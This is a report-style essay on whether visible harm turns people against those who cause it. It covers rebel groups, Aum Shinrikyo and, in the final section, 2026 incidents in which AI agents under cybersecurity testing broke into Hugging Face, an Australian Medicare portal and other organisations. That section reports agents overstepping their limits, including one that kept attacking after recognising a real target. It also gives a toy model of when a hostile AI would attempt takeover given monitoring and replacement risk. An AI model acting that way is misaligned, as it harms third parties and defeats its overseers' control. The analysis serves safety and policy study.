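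The militias defended their villages but also abused civilians. Sierra Leone's truth commission attributed about 60 percent of the abuses reported to it to the RUF and about 6 percent to the Civil Defence Forces, some of whose members killed suspected collaborators. Civilians mobilised within the first five years of the war, but it lasted almost eleven, and the rebels' enemies gained the upper hand only when a well-funded force with helicopters was fighting beside them.

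### The Taliban: harm that cost them little support

The Taliban governed most of Afghanistan from 1996 until the American invasion of 2001, then returned as insurgents. They had refuge in Pakistan and an income that did not rely on donations from villagers. *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Imai and Blair, 2011) describes how the Taliban protected opium farmers from the state in return for a share of the revenue. But the Taliban also wanted to govern these farmers, so they depended on civilian support more than the LRA did. They ran mobile courts with a reputation for being harsh but honest.

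The Taliban killed an estimated 2,080 civilians in 2010, while the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led foreign force, killed 440. If Afghans judged each side by how many civilians it killed, the Taliban should have been losing the contest for public opinion.

Asking villagers directly which side they supported was risky, because an honest answer could get them killed. The final version of the study, by Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), therefore relies on an endorsement experiment. Interviewers described four reforms that both the Taliban and foreign forces had publicly endorsed, such as building new prisons to relieve overcrowding, and asked each man how strongly he agreed with them. They told a random third of the men that the Taliban had proposed the reforms, told another third that foreign forces had, and named nobody to the rest. If men who heard the Taliban's name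 liked the reforms more than men who heard no name, the difference measures support for the Taliban without any man having to reveal his opinion.

The interviews, held in January and February 2011, covered 2,754 men in 204 villages. The villages were in five provinces where most people are Pashtun, the ethnic group from which the Taliban draw most of their members. Thirty-seven percent of the men said that foreign forces had harmed them or their families in the past year, and 33 percent said the same of the Taliban. Harm included damage to property.

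| Who had harmed the man or his family | His support for the Taliban | His support for ISAF |
|---|---|---|
| ISAF | Much higher | Much lower |
| The Taliban | Slightly lower | No clear difference |

The Taliban thus gained support from harm by foreign forces, who gained none when the Taliban did the harm. The researchers measured support by how far an endorsement shifted a man's position on reform, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the men's positions differed. The gap between the two effects was 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.81. The asymmetry seems clear, but its size is very uncertain.

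Lyall and colleagues explain this by intergroup bias, the tendency to judge members of one's own group more kindly than outsiders. People see harm done by outsiders as proof of the outsiders' character, but blame circumstances when their own side does the same. A farmer whose son is killed by a Taliban roadside bomb may reason that the Taliban would not have planted it if the foreigners had not been using the road.

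Differences between Pashtun tribes support this explanation. In tribes that had sided with the Taliban, men whom the group had harmed supported it slightly more than other men did. In other tribes, harm by the Taliban modestly reduced support for the group. The men also thought the Taliban took precautions to protect civilians more often than the foreign forces did, rating the Taliban 1.92 and the foreign forces 0.56 on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (always).

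These ratings also fit Kalyvas's theory, which doesn't assume bias. A villager who believed that the Taliban mostly killed people who worked for the government could expect to stay safe by keeping away from the government, but he could do little to avoid an air strike or a night raid on the wrong house. The Taliban's bombs killed many people who had done nothing, but villagers may not have seen it that way. However, Lyall and colleagues found that territorial control explained little of the variation in attitudes, which counts against part of Kalyvas's theory.

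How each side treated its victims afterwards may also matter. More than 60 percent of the men whom the Taliban had harmed said that the Taliban approached them afterwards, usually with a funeral speech praising the dead and some food, fuel or money. ISAF approached only 16 percent of its victims. Among those it approached, typically with a payment of about $2,500, the damage to its standing nearly disappeared. But its units were more likely to pay where they expected a friendly reception, so the payments may explain only part of this result.

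The experiment randomised the endorsements but not the harm, which the study measured from the men's own reports. A man who already favoured the Taliban may have been quicker to blame foreigners for his ruined field. ISAF's records give some grounds for this suspicion, because they attributed 89 percent of incidents with civilian casualties in 2010 to the Taliban, whereas the men reported slightly more harm by ISAF. Property damage, which ISAF did not systematically record, could account for some of the gap. The researchers also found no consistent relationship between attitudes and the number of recorded attacks near a village, although one would expect some relationship if violence itself changed opinions.

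The sample also excludes women, most city-dwellers and nearly all of Afghanistan's other ethnic groups. Hazaras and Tajiks had more reason to see the Taliban as outsiders. In a 2014 summary, Lyall, Blair and Imai write that the Taliban had far more latitude than the foreign forces to harm civilians, but could not do so without repercussions. This is consistent with the finding by Wright and colleagues that Afghans gave the security forces intelligence after insurgents abused civilians, since one angry villager can inform even when average opinion in the village barely changes.

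Some villagers also revolted. In 2012 people in Andar, a Pashtun district south of Kabul, took up arms after the local Taliban closed schools. They drove the insurgents out of dozens of villages, but commanders with other agendas and government money soon took over the movement. It never spread across the Pashtun countryside as the Awakening had across central Iraq. The government's local police, village forces that American troops helped set up, protected some places and preyed on others.

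In the Asia Foundation's 2019 annual survey, 85 percent of Afghans said they had no sympathy for the Taliban. The survey asked directly, and its interviewers could not reach many Taliban-held areas, so the true figure was probably lower. Even so, a large majority of Afghans may well have opposed the group that took Kabul on 15 August 2021. The United States had agreed in February 2020 to withdraw its troops, and the Afghan army lost the air support and contractors it relied on. Many soldiers in isolated outposts, often short of food and pay, accepted Taliban offers to let them go home rather than die for a government that could not supply them. These offers worked only because the soldiers believed the Taliban would keep their word, which the Taliban did not always do.

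### What these groups still needed

Each group had replaced the goodwill of many villagers with something else, which left it exposed to whoever could take that away.

| Group | What it relied on | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| LRA | Sudanese weapons and bases; people to abduct | Sudan let the Ugandan army in, then lost the territory; the group fled to areas with fewer people |
| RUF | Diamond fields; Liberian help; captives | Opponents contested the fields; the UN banned Liberia's diamond exports |
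| Taliban | Refuge in Pakistan; taxes and opium; recruits from Pashtun villages | They kept all three until they won |

Losing civilian support did the LRA and the RUF little harm. They could mutilate people without running short of fighters, so their leaders had less reason to stop. This independence from civilians is probably also part of the reason the worst-behaved groups in these cases had so few supporters to begin with.

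Even groups that could do without civilian goodwill suffered serious damage from the opponents who mobilized against them, such as the Kamajors and the Arrow Boys. But these militias made lasting gains only when they had better weapons or fought alongside a stronger army, and many of the most important decisions had little to do with disgust at the violence. Sudan abandoned the LRA mainly to improve its relations with Washington and to end its own civil war. Acholi hatred of the LRA would not have stopped Sudan from keeping its bases in the south if it had wanted to.

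Coercion also creates a weakness, because captives may try to escape at any time and the group has to guard them every night, whereas volunteers leave only after the group disappoints them. The LRA could survive this weakness as long as it could retreat across a border and raid villages.

The Taliban do not fit this pattern well, since they went on recruiting willing fighters and bargaining with village elders. In the Pashtun countryside, at least, they seem to have lost little of the support they needed as a result of their killings. Many villagers there blamed someone else for the deaths, which an observer who expected a backlash from the death toll alone might have missed.

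All three groups are also known because they lasted. Others that relied on a patron or a mine may have collapsed within a year or two when the money stopped, leaving much less to study.

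## Japan: Aum Shinrikyo after the 1995 sarin attack

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, lived on its members' donations and its own businesses rather than on loot or supplies from a foreign state, and had little need for the goodwill of outsiders. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains heading for the government district, killing 14 people, one of whom died in 2020. Police raided the group two days later, and by the end of the year it had lost its leader, its legal status and control of its assets. But Aum had been killing people since 1989, and the state had left it alone for most of that time.

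### A rich group that few people voted for

Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind yoga teacher whose real name was Chizuo Matsumoto, founded Aum Shinrikyo in 1984. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reports that the group's wealth grew from less than 430 million yen in 1989 to more than 100 billion yen, about $1 billion, in 1995. Some of the money came from a chain of computer shops.

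Aum Shinrikyo had 11,400 members in Japan in 1995, according to the official count in the Ministry of Justice's *オウム真理教 特別企画*, a feature on the group. About 1,400 of them had given up ordinary life to join full-time. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations estimated that the group had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, with three times as many in Russia as in Japan. That would mean at most 10,000 to 15,000 in Japan, which is consistent with the Japanese count.

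Aum sought public approval once, in February 1990, when Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. All of them lost. Asahara got about 1,700 of some 500,000 votes, and blamed a state conspiracy. The group then began arming itself, and its plans gave it little reason to care whether the public liked it. It recruited scientists, produced chemical weapons and tried to make biological ones. Asahara taught that killing could be a form of salvation, and the Senate staff concluded that the leaders were willing to kill hundreds of thousands of people.

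### Why the police left it alone for five years

In November 1989 Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for parents who were trying to get their children out of the group, along with his wife and baby son. The family disappeared, and the police did not solve the case until after the subway attack, although an Aum follower had tipped them off.

Three months before the Sakamoto murders, the Tokyo government had registered Aum as a religious corporation, which gave it tax breaks and made officials reluctant to investigate it. The law on religious corporations dated from the years after the Second World War and was meant to keep the state from persecuting religions again. Police could still investigate a religious group for crimes, but experts and officials told the Senate staff that this was almost impossible in practice. They thought the lack of any response to the murders encouraged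 Aum to commit worse crimes.

The law does not fully explain why the police failed to raid Aum sooner. In October 1990 they searched its facilities and arrested members over violations of a land-use law, according to the Ministry of Justice. The searches followed protests by villagers in Kyushu, where the group planned to build. If the police could raid a religious corporation over land, they could presumably have raided it over a missing family. Takashi Kakimi, who took charge of criminal investigations at the National Police Agency in 1993, told The Japan Times (2025) that the agency did not then regard Aum as dangerous. Officials who spoke to the Senate staff soon after the subway attack may have found it easier to blame the law than to admit this.

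Aum's choice of victims also helped it escape attention. Before 1994 it mostly killed critics and its own members, whose deaths it could hide. These killings were selective by Kalyvas's definition. They frightened the group's opponents but gave the wider public little reason to feel threatened.

### Nine months between two gas attacks

On 27 June 1994 Aum released sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, killing eight people. The attack was conspicuous, but the Nagano police wrongly suspected a local resident, Yoshiyuki Kono, and much of the press followed them. Kono and his family were themselves victims of the gas. *The Sentencing of Asahara* notes that the Nagano police formally apologised to him only in 2002. While Kono was under suspicion, the public directed its anger at him, which did Aum no harm.

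Evidence against Aum nevertheless accumulated. The table draws on a review of Kakimi's 2025 book, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, and on The Asahi Shimbun's interview with him, *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025).

| Date | What the police learned or did |
|---|---|
| Early August 1994 | Learned that the injured included a judge hearing a case about Aum, and that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals usable for sarin |
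| 16 November | Found traces of sarin in soil from near Aum's compound at Kamikuishiki, at the foot of Mount Fuji |
| 25 November | Drew up a plan to search Aum's facilities with 600 investigators |
| 15 December | Decided after an hour's meeting that a search was premature |
| 24 February 1995 | Decided to search in early March with about 3,000 investigators |
| 17 March | Effectively settled on 22 March |
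| 19 March | Met again and disagreed about the arrangements |

By the time of the subway attack, the police had known about the sarin traces for four months. One reason for the delay in raiding Aum was that Japan's police forces are organised by prefecture, and only three of them had a case against the group. The Tokyo police had the people and equipment for a large raid but no jurisdiction until 28 February 1995, when Aum members abducted a notary office employee in the capital, Kiyoshi Kariya, who died in captivity.

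The police also feared that a raid on a sarin plant would kill their own officers, and they needed protective clothing from the military. They planned to base the search on two confinement cases but lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in either. Kakimi now says that the suspicion of sarin was reason enough to search before finishing these investigations, and that he feels responsible for the indecision.

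The slow mobilization of Aum's opponents may have helped provoke its deadliest attack. A police officer told the book's reviewer that Aum attacked the subway because it had learned of the coming raid, apparently hoping to create a diversion. Six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so a leak is plausible.

### What changed after 20 March

Before the attack, the police had already chosen 22 March for their first raid, so the attack cannot have caused it. The attack probably had more influence on how far the state went afterwards. Mullins, in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan*, describes a nationwide investigation by some 2,000 officers, who had arrested more than 200 members by mid-May. By October the police had made about 400 arrests.

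Aum denied responsibility. Its spokesman, Fumihiro Joyu, said that the group could not have made sarin and was itself the victim. In April, Aum asked in one of its magazines what sort of culprit would attack the subway when the police and the press already suspected him of having sarin. These denials might have been believed after the Matsumoto attack, but the police were now inside the group's buildings and could check whether it had made sarin.

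The arrests did not immediately stop the violence. On the evening of 16 May, the day of Asahara's arrest, a parcel bomb addressed to Tokyo's governor exploded outside his office and blew off several of his secretary's fingers.

On 30 October a Tokyo court ordered Aum dissolved as a religious corporation, and a higher court upheld the order on 19 December. Aum lost its tax advantages, but its members remained free to worship and do business together. Its money was already running out, since donations had fallen and victims were claiming compensation. By the time a court froze its assets in December, Aum had sold property or put it in other names, so the victims recovered only part of what it had owned.

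Public anger also made it possible for parliament to tighten the law for religious groups that had no part in the attack. In December 1995 it passed an amendment that required religious corporations to submit financial accounts each year and put those active in more than one prefecture under the Education Ministry. Most religious bodies objected. Many observers thought politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party were using Aum as a pretext to weaken Soka Gakkai, a large Buddhist movement that supported their opponents. The political scientist Axel Klein describes the effect on these other groups as collective punishment.

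The public would not accept every measure against Aum. In July 1996 the agency in charge of monitoring subversive groups asked to use a 1952 law that would have banned Aum from recruiting, raising money and publishing its teachings. Lawyers and religious groups protested, and many of them considered the law unconstitutional. In January 1997 an independent commission unanimously refused the request because it saw too little evidence of future danger. Kono, who had himself been the public's chief suspect, had meanwhile been arguing on television that Aum's members should be presumed innocent until convicted.

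A 1999 law gave the state a milder power to require groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder to report their members and assets every three months and let officials inspect their premises. The commission has renewed this surveillance of Aum's successors eight times. On 2 November 2026 the agency requested a ninth renewal, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求 9回目 報告事項に金品受け取りの仕組みを追加*, 2026). The agency had carried out 106 inspections since the previous renewal.

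### What is left of Aum

Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in July 2018. Aum has three main successors: Aleph, the largest; a faction that broke away from Aleph in 2015; and Hikari no Wa, which Joyu founded in 2007. The later figures in this table cover all the successors and come mostly from the Ministry of Justice's *オウム真理教の危険性* (2025).

| | 1995 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members in Japan | 11,400 | About 1,600 |
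| Of whom full-time | About 1,400 | About 250 |
| Sites in Japan | 35 | 30 |
| Assets | More than 100 billion yen | About 67 million yen reported |

Aum's successors have about 86 percent fewer members than Aum had and almost none of its money, but they have almost as many sites. According to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Aleph, Aum Supreme Truth Cult’s Successor, Fails to Report ¥700 Million* (2025), the agency estimates that companies linked to Aleph hold about 700 million yen that Aleph has not reported. Aleph apparently wants to avoid paying this money to Aum's victims, to whom it owes about 1 billion yen. Even with the unreported money, the successors have less than 1 percent of the assets Aum had.

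*Aum Shinrikyo Successors Continue to Gain New Young Members* reports that more than 860 people joined Aum's three successor groups in the ten years to 2023, and that just over half were in their twenties or younger. Aleph, one of the groups, hides its name when it approaches people, and later tells them that conspirators framed Asahara for the subway attack. This is easier to believe for people too young to remember 1995. Recruitment stalled after March 2023, when the Public Security Examination Commission (公安審査委員会) began closing Aleph's training halls and forbidding it to accept gifts. In September 2026 the commission extended these bans for six months and applied them to 15 sites, according to its summary of the decision, *決定の概要* (2026).

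The danger posed by the successors is harder to judge. The agency maintains that all three still follow Asahara and keep a doctrine that encourages murder, while Joyu says that Hikari no Wa has broken with him. The agency has some interest in finding them dangerous. When it tried to use the 1952 law, critics accused it of looking for a new purpose because the end of the Cold War had left it with fewer communists to watch. None of the successors has carried out a mass killing, which could mean that they are harmless or that the surveillance works.

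The agency also says that Asahara's second son has secretly directed Aleph since about 2014. He denies ever having been a member and is suing the government over an attempted inspection of his home, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026). Police who searched the home he shared with his mother found tens of millions of yen in cash, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Police seize tens of millions of yen in raid on home* (2026).

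### Why the crackdown succeeded

It was mainly people who had never supported Aum who destroyed it. They had no votes or donations to withdraw, but they could back the police, the courts and new laws. Supporters also left. Even if all 400 people arrested by October 1995 were members in Japan, they made up less than 4 percent of the membership there, so most of the decline must have come from members who left or were never replaced. Some were presumably horrified by what the group had done. Others may have left because their leaders were in prison and their neighbours wanted them gone. It is impossible to say how many would have stayed if the state had done nothing.

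The police also knew where to look, because Aum owned registered buildings and its most committed members lived in them. Ishizawa (2025), in *30 Years After Sarin Attack Former Police Officer Recalls Arrest of Aum*, reports that officers found Asahara in a hidden room at Kamikuishiki eight weeks after the attack. Unlike Joseph Kony, he had not fled abroad or into a forest. A group with scattered members, or with a leader nobody could arrest, might have survived the same public anger for years.

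Finally, Aum's weapons worked much less well than its leaders had hoped. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* reports no human injuries from Aum's attempted biological attacks in and around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993. These attempts provoked no backlash because nobody knew they had happened. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau 2001) concludes that the group failed to build a biological weapon capable of mass casualties despite its money, staff and motivation. Success would certainly have provoked a reaction, but too late for many of the victims. Aum's opponents had time to organise after the subway attack because the group had not managed to kill on the scale it wanted.

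## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and whether harm by AI unites people against it

In July 2026 two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. Nobody died, but the reaction is the best evidence so far on whether harm by AI makes people organise against it, as the Japanese state eventually did against Aum Shinrikyo.

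AI safety researchers call a harmful but limited incident a "warning shot" if it could move people to act before a worse one. They disagree about whether warning shots would help against a rogue AI, a system that pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

### What the agents did

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. One of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it.

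In response to the announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first in April.

More cases came out over the following months. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company also warned dozens of organisations that agents had entered their systems.

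| Victim | Whose agents | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's | Hundreds of agents attacked its main systems for about two and a half days |
| Four accounts on other online services | OpenAI's | Relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and read the other two |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI's | Read non-public files |
| Dozens of other organisations | OpenAI's | Entered their systems and sometimes reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses |
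| OpenAI | Its own | Got administrator access to the system that stores its passwords and keys |
| A company | Anthropic's | Took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| A security company and others | Anthropic's | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems within about an hour |
| Another company | Anthropic's | Broke into an application connected to the internet |

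The Australian breach is the best documented of the later discoveries. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

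Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that the government had no evidence that the agent had seen personal information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sounds more alarming, listing attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". Both governments had reasons to slant their accounts, since California was suing OpenAI and Australia was describing a weakness in its own security.

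Most of these agents were doing tasks that people had set them, using methods nobody had approved, so they were not rogue in the sense defined above, despite the headlines. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. One of them stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but another recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how people react to AI that ignores limits than of how they would react to AI that seeks power.

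### What the companies did

The clearest early consequences for the companies were self-imposed. OpenAI shut down the prototype, restricted researchers' access to it and tightened controls on its research computers, which it said would slow its research. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem. Both companies asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine what had happened.

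These measures were limited. OpenAI said the stricter controls would last while it fixed the security flaws. It also said that no model it was planning to release had been involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so it had no need to delay its products because of the attack. Neither company stopped developing more capable models.

OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents on 27 June. The staff on call investigated and decided the test could continue. OpenAI announced in July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. But according to California's complaint, the company now says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

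### How governments reacted

| Date in 2026 | Reaction | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | The White House says it is monitoring the incident | None |
| 23 July | Members of Congress propose a power to shut down dangerous models | None unless it becomes law |
| September | Australia starts an investigation, a taskforce and a review | Public money and staff time |
| September | California orders OpenAI to hand over information | Legal work |
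| 29 September | A public-interest law group sues OpenAI | Legal work |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | None |
| October | The European Commission asks both companies for information | Staff time |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Legal work, with a risk of fines and a court order |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations | None yet, with a risk of fines |

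Members of Congress quickly made proposals. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the first bill two days after OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, adds that a Democrat and a Republican co-wrote it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model does something dangerous that its developers did not expect. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models.

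The Trump administration did less. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration was following events and that Trump's technology adviser received a briefing. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue* describes criticism of this response from both parties. In June, before the disclosures, Trump had signed an order creating a framework for the government to check the most advanced models for up to a month before public release. Such checks would come too late to prevent harm during a company's internal tests, which is when these agents caused it.

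Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the Senate hearing, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would let China take the lead.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Altman of his "extreme concern" and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). The breach strengthened his government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

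The European Commission's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, but the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

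California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about its testing. The state wants OpenAI to give up profits and pay $2,500 for each violation, so the fines depend on how a court counts violations. They would total $200,000 if it counted each of 80 losses of control, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. An injunction might matter more than a fine of either size, because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

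In early December the lawsuit was three weeks old, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, and Australia's law was still a plan. But five months is a short time for courts and legislatures, so it is too early to conclude that the reaction will produce only statements.

### What the polls can and cannot tell

An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Americans felt much the same before the break-ins, so the result may not be a reaction to them. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up.

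In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. The one large increase came in the months after the release of ChatGPT, when people were hearing much more about AI but AI agents had not yet carried out any attack comparable to the 2026 break-ins.

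Measuring the effect of the break-ins would require polls that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after July 2026, like Pew's polls of Jordanians before and after the Amman bombings. The AP-NORC result also doesn't measure how much people care. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast but still use it every day and vote based on food prices.

### The case that a scare would move governments

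People who expect warning shots to work often start with the self-interest of leaders. Most disasters kill people whom leaders will never meet, but a rogue AI that took control of a country would remove its rulers from power and might kill them. Even a ruler who cared nothing for the public would have reason to stop it. Rival governments would too, since none of them would gain from an AI that obeyed nobody.

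Governments can also act quickly when they feel threatened. In March 2020, many responded to COVID-19 by closing schools, borders and much of their economies within weeks, though few people would have thought this politically possible in January.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the opposite lesson from the pandemic in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the pandemic, some experts worried about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory accident caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, but such work was continuing largely unhindered when they wrote in August 2025. They acknowledge in a note that the United States seemed inclined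 to stop funding it.

The two readings of the pandemic are compatible. Governments accepted enormous losses to fight an immediate danger but did much less about a possible source of the next pandemic. If they treated AI the same way, they would shut down a system that was visibly attacking people but let companies keep building its successors.

The 2026 incidents barely test the argument about self-interest, because they put no leader in danger. The Australian and American responses offer slight support for it. In Australia, the agents broke into the government's own portal, and the prime minister took up the matter himself. In the United States, where the best-known victim was a private company, the White House monitored the situation. But Australia also has less to lose by regulating OpenAI, because it is a foreign company. California, however, sued even though much of the industry is based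 there.

The Senate hearing points to a weakness in the argument. A senator who fears China more than AI may respond to a frightening demonstration of AI by wanting his own country to have the technology first. After the Hugging Face attack, some experts called for talks between the United States and China. Without an agreement, fear could lead the two countries to race faster to develop AI.

### Whether weak systems would act before strong ones

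The other reason to expect a useful warning is that developers build weaker systems before stronger ones. If some of these systems seek power, the early ones may try to take it clumsily and fail in public. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people, "don't give warning shots". They argue that a system able to take power would do nothing alarming until people could no longer stop it.

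The two claims concern different systems, so both could be true. Much depends on how long a hostile system can wait without hurting its chances. Suppose its chance of a successful takeover is p today and grows by g with each month it waits. Each month there is also a probability q that its developers replace it or discover that it is hostile. If it waits a month, its chance is (1 − q)(p + g), so it does best to act as soon as p is above g(1 − q)/q. The invented numbers below assume that g is 5 percentage points.

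| Monthly risk of replacement or discovery | Chance of success at which it acts | Attempts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 45% | 55% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |

A system that expects to last for years can wait until it is almost certain to win, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict. If developers replace their models every few months, a system has to risk acting early and will usually fail. Close monitoring also pushes a system to act early, so even when it misses the system's preparations, it can lead to a failed attempt that serves as a warning.

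The calculation assumes that the system estimates its chances accurately and cares only about being the one to take over. A system that overestimated its chances would act sooner, which would help people. A system that expected its successor to share its aims would lose little by being replaced, and might never risk an attempt.

The agents of 2026 were trying to get test answers or statistics, so their behaviour is no evidence about whether a hostile AI would hide. But the incidents do show that harm by AI can easily go unnoticed even when nobody is trying to hide it. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, learned of its breach from OpenAI nearly three months later, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

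A visible incident can lead companies to find hidden ones, which is one reason to think warning shots help. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and had identified all three of its incidents by the next day. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing what it called billions of test and training runs. These searches worked because the companies had kept records of what their models did. They would not have those records for a system that had copied itself to someone else's computers.

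### Who gets the blame

Even a clear disaster might not turn people against building more capable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because a superintelligence would give no warning, any warning must come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it. They imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. The AI companies might then blame bad people and say they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against the next pandemic. Or they might say that the AI was too stupid to realise what it was helping with, so the answer is a smarter one.

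People offered several competing explanations for the 2026 breach. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press story, collected some of them within two days, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue.

| Who | What they blamed or stressed | What they wanted |
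|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Models that are too capable | A global effort to stop making them smarter |
| California's attorney general | OpenAI's careless testing | A court order and fines |
| Anthropic, about its own incidents | Badly run tests and models that misread their situation | Tighter controls, closer monitoring and more training |
| Clem Delangue | Companies that work on safety in secret | Open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender" |

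Delangue's answer is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, since AI agents had just attacked his company and he wanted more people to have AI. OpenAI likewise argued that models with advanced hacking skills should help security teams find weaknesses first, and it gave Hugging Face special access to its own models. They may have been right, since Hugging Face had used AI to detect the intrusion and reconstruct what happened, and better tools for defenders probably do help in many kinds of computer security. But it means harm by AI can increase demand for AI, which hardly ever happens with an armed group.

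Some people doubted that the attack was as remarkable as it sounded. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that OpenAI was trying to raise money, and that investors take reports of dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. Others said it was unsurprising that a model hacked when a company had switched off its safeguards and asked it to. These objections are partly right, but they don't fit the Medicare breach well, because that agent, which also lacked the usual safeguards, had been asked to research medical spending.

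Journalists and officials also got details wrong. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) says the models had "broken out" of isolation, but Anthropic said that none of its models had deliberately tried to escape. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had released the experimental model, but OpenAI says it never intended to release it.

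The confusion did not stop people from acting. California's complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. This view made the state more willing to act, because it could sue a company but not a model. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the law group behind the September lawsuit, which argues similarly that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. Misplaced blame protects the culprit when it falls on someone who cannot stop the harm, as when the Nagano police suspected a victim of Aum's gas attack. A company running a dangerous model can stop it, so blaming the company may work nearly as well as blaming the AI.

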